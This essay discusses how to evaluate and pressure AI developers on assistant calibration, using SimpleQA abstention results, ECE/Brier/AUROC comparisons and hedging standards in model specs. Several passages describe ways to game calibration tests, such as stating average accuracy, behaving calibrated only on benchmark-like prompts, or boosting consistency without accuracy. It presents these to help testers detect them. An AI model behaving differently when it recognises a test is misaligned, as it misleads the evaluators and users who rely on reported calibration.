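Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) argues for acting early mainly because, in AI, "you get what you can measure". It proposes "epistemic virtue evals", an open set of tests for qualities such as calibration, clarity and resistance to sycophancy, with regular rankings that journalists can use. The calibration test would apply proper scoring rules to the probabilities assistants state on many subjects. A clarity test would penalize hedging that hides what the assistant is committing to, such as blanket hedging. The organizers would sometimes change their methods to make the tests harder to game.

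Forethought expects developers to train their models to do well on such tests. The rankings would also counter the incentive to build products that hold users' attention rather than help them. Most people would never look at the rankings, but Forethought hopes that journalists and other influential people would. It argues that even a rough test of these qualities would be better than none. The proposal is a sketch, so it doesn't show that rankings would change products. But Anthropic already reports its results on AA-Omniscience, so outside tests can at least influence what a developer measures.

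Pressure on developers could also help fund the missing research, since only they can train closed assistants or examine their activations. Forethought wants to interest AI companies, governments and large funders in this work, and wants organizations with less money but better incentives to publish evaluations. It also doubts that early adoption makes trust lock-in more likely, because some tool will come first anyway.

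Researchers are already trying several ways to make assistants signal doubt. For example, *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* describes a model that learned to mark risky steps in its reasoning before it settled on an answer. A developer could use such a marker to trigger a web search or a second check.

In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden advises against work that greater computing power will make obsolete or that industry already has strong incentives to do. Some progress on calibration will probably come without outside pressure. Companies that sell coding agents, for instance, want their models to recognize when a program is likely to fail. They have less reason to make an assistant sound unsure to a customer, since people tend to prefer confident answers. Outside pressure is therefore likely to matter more for the confidence that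 assistants express to users.

Finnveden thinks benchmarks are a relatively lasting contribution because a good one can motivate work for a long time. Independent evaluators could also report what share of an assistant's statements are clearly true, debatable or clearly false. Finnveden also suggests testing whether people answer questions on a topic better or worse after discussing it with an assistant. That test could detect a misleading confidence display even if the assistant had a very low ECE.

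### Do differences between assistants reflect priorities or trade-offs?

Among assistants of similar ability, some guess far more often than others when they don't know an answer, which suggests that developers' priorities matter as well as the state of the science. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also supports this. It found that among several leading models, higher accuracy was not associated with fewer false answers or better calibration. A model with only 4 billion parameters, trained to abstain when uncertain, was about as well calibrated as the leading models.

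But a developer that allows more guessing may have made a reasonable trade-off. An assistant that abstains more often usually gives fewer right answers, and some customers would rather have a guess they can check. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) measured this trade-off on the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. Four models first answered normally. Then each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. The table gives the share of all questions each model got right or wrong, with the wrong answers calculated from the paper's scores.

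| Model | Right, normal | Right, with check | Wrong, normal | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but it also lowered accuracy in all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. For every 100 questions, GPT-5 lost 7 right answers and avoided 30 wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro had the least favorable ratio, losing 10 right answers to avoid 19 wrong ones. Even for Gemini 3 Pro, the check is worthwhile if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one.

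The trade-off can be much smaller. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% of the SimpleQA questions right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the rest. That is 2 fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. On this evidence, only a user who thinks wrong answers are almost harmless should prefer o4-mini.

Trade-offs can explain why one assistant abstains more than another, but they don't justify stating a guess as fact. An assistant can give its best guess and say it is unsure, so users still benefit from the answer. If a developer has accepted more wrong answers to get more right ones, publishing both figures would let customers judge that choice.

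### Publishing calibration results

The easiest demand is for developers to publish how closely their assistants' stated confidence matches their accuracy. A developer would have its assistant answer a few thousand questions and give a probability for each answer, then report the ECE, Brier score, AUROC, accuracy and number of refusals for each subject. Outside groups could check the results with private questions, as ConfidenceBench already does on a small scale.

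A developer could still game the results. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 test questions. It states 95% confidence on 600 of them and gets 510 (85%) right, then states 75% on the other 400 and gets 200 (50%) right. Its overall accuracy is 71%, while its average confidence is 87%. The developer could improve the assistant's ECE by training it to state 71% for every answer or by correcting each confidence level separately.

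| What the assistant states | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or 75%, as before | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.70 |
| 71% for every answer | 0 | 0.206 | 0.50 |
| 85% or 50%, matching each group's accuracy | 0 | 0.177 | 0.70 |

Lowering every number to 71% produces a perfect ECE and a slightly better Brier score, so a developer could truthfully report an improvement on both in a press release. But the assistant has become less useful. Before the change, a user who checked every answer below 80% would have checked 400 answers and found 200 of the 290 errors, whereas now the same user would have to check all 1,000.

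Finlay and colleagues report AUROC alongside the ECE and Brier score to catch models that state their average accuracy every time. In the example, the fall in AUROC from 0.70 to 0.50 reveals this behavior.

Results for each subject would also expose an assistant that always states 71%. If it is right on only half of the legal questions, 71% is 21 points too high for them. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) found that averages can hide such gaps even when nobody is gaming the score. A developer could respond by training the assistant to state its average accuracy in each subject. This would give a low ECE for every subject and an overall AUROC above 0.50, but someone who asked only legal questions would still see the same number every time. Testers can catch this by measuring AUROC within each subject.

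A developer could also leave out the questions the assistant refuses, or train it on the test questions. ConfidenceBench prevents both by counting refusals as guesses and keeping its questions private.

### Ending the reward for guessing

Developers could also stop using tests that reward a guess more than an abstention. The *Nature* paper develops Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state the marking rule in each question, an approach it calls an open rubric. A test can also give credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors. Giving 0.75 points for abstaining creates the same incentive as deducting 3 points for a wrong answer.

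Changing the marking is easy, but models also have to learn to follow it. When the researchers stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so always abstaining would have scored higher. Training may solve this. An earlier method failed to teach models to behave differently at different confidence targets, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents one that teaches them to answer or abstain according to the target in the prompt.

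Open rubrics, which state how answers are marked, also make improvements more attractive to developers. Under these rubrics, the consistency check raised the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero, where the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Developers would therefore no longer have to accept a worse headline score to add the check.

Outsiders can read the marking rules of a public benchmark, but companies rarely disclose the rewards they use in training. Outsiders can still test the assistant by asking the same questions with different penalties and checking whether it abstains more as the penalty rises. A developer could pass this test by making the assistant cautious only when the prompt mentions a penalty. The *Nature* paper acknowledges that users rarely state a threshold, so testers should also include ordinary questions with no marking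 rule. They would also need a way to mark hedged answers, because the paper's scheme covers only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

### Giving a meaningful number on request

A third demand is that an assistant give a meaningful probability when someone asks for one. This fits OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, the assistant should avoid percentages unless the user or developer requests them.

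*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* lists the main steps a company could take. The company could fit a correction that makes stated confidence match accuracy, often separately for each subject and type of question. It could also verify answers with a second model or a tool, and require greater reliability before high-stakes actions. These steps are practical for short questions with known answers and for checkable claims within longer answers.

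Testers should ask for a model's confidence in several ways. Meyer and colleagues found that switching between equivalent prompts could change a model's confidence in the same answer enough to alter a decision based on a threshold, such as whether to check the answer.

Another test is whether an assistant acts on the confidence it states. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models can state useful confidence but mostly fail to use it to decide well when to abstain. For example, if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, an assistant that states 60% confidence should abstain, and if it answers, either its stated confidence or its decision is wrong.

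A developer could appear to meet this demand by correcting the assistant's confidence only when a prompt resembles a known benchmark. A request for "a probability from 0 to 100" in a fixed format is easy to recognize. Testers should therefore also use questions people might type, such as "how sure are you about that?"

### Hedging faithfully by default

The leading developers already say they want their assistants to express doubt without being asked. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude should avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has, which is close to the definition of faithful calibration. It also treats deliberately vague answers as dishonest when they are meant to avoid controversy. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that an assistant should express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the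 company's August 2026 update to its specification added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Critics can therefore ask both companies to show that they meet their own standards.

The standards leave much undecided, however. The October 2025 specification ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order doesn't determine when to hedge. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.7, 0, −0.2 and −1 points. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected scores are

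$$\text{confident: } 2p-1,\qquad \text{hedged: } 0.9p-0.2,\qquad \text{no answer: } 0.$$

The assistant should then abstain when $p$ is below about 22%, hedge when it is between there and about 73%, and answer confidently above that. Other values in the same order would move both thresholds, so two developers could follow the same ranking and produce assistants that hedge at very different rates.

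Models often fail to hedge unless the prompt tells them to. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues found that an instruction to express uncertainty raised models' faithfulness scores by up to 0.2, and that its exact wording made no consistent difference. A developer could add such an instruction today. Much larger gains would require training that researchers have tested only on small models.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests whether its models follow the specification. The test uses 596 short conversations to cover 225 specific points. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply from 1 to 7 five times, and the reply passes if the median grade is 6 or 7. Pass rates ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. With fewer than three conversations per point on average, the test provides little evidence about hedging in particular. Also, a grader that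 reads one reply can see whether it contains a hedge, but not whether the hedge matches the model's intrinsic confidence. To check the match, a tester would have to ask the same question repeatedly and compare the wording with the consistency of the answers, which requires only ordinary access to the assistant.

But developers can game this test too, by making the answers more consistent without making them more accurate. Suppose a model names one director in 60% of its samples and another in 40%, and its more frequent answer is right 60% of the time on questions of this kind. A faithful assistant would hedge. If the developer trains the model to give the more frequent answer every time, its sampling consistency rises to 100%, and a confident answer counts as perfectly faithful even though 40% of such answers are still wrong. Testers should therefore measure factual calibration alongside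 faithfulness wherever they can mark the answers.

### Guaranteeing calibration in all chat

The most ambitious demand is a guarantee that an assistant's confidence is calibrated in every kind of conversation. Taken literally, this would require perfect knowledge. Calibration would have to hold for every possible group of answers, including the group made up of only the wrong ones, and the assistant would have to state 0% confidence in each of those. A workable guarantee must therefore name the groups it covers.

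Checking even a modest list of groups would take a lot of work. To estimate a true accuracy of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, a tester needs about 250 independent marked answers. If the guarantee covers 20 subjects, 5 languages, 3 lengths of conversation and 5 levels of confidence, there are 1,500 groups, and the tester needs about 375,000 marked answers. The tester would have to repeat most of that work for each new model. Marking more answers still wouldn't cover requests where experts disagree about what a correct answer is.

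A developer could appear to comply by choosing what counts as a claim. If it counted only dates and names, for example, it could call a page of legal advice well calibrated without testing the advice itself. It could also make the assistant decline questions on difficult subjects.

Making the guarantee a legal requirement would also risk political misuse. Finnveden thinks a law against blatant falsehoods by AI could be good if judges applied it reasonably and set a high bar, but very harmful if it were used to push political agendas. A law on calibration would raise the same problem, because someone would have to decide which answers to contested questions were correct. It would be easier to enforce a narrower rule that let developers call an assistant's confidence calibrated only for the subjects and languages in which they had published reproducible results.
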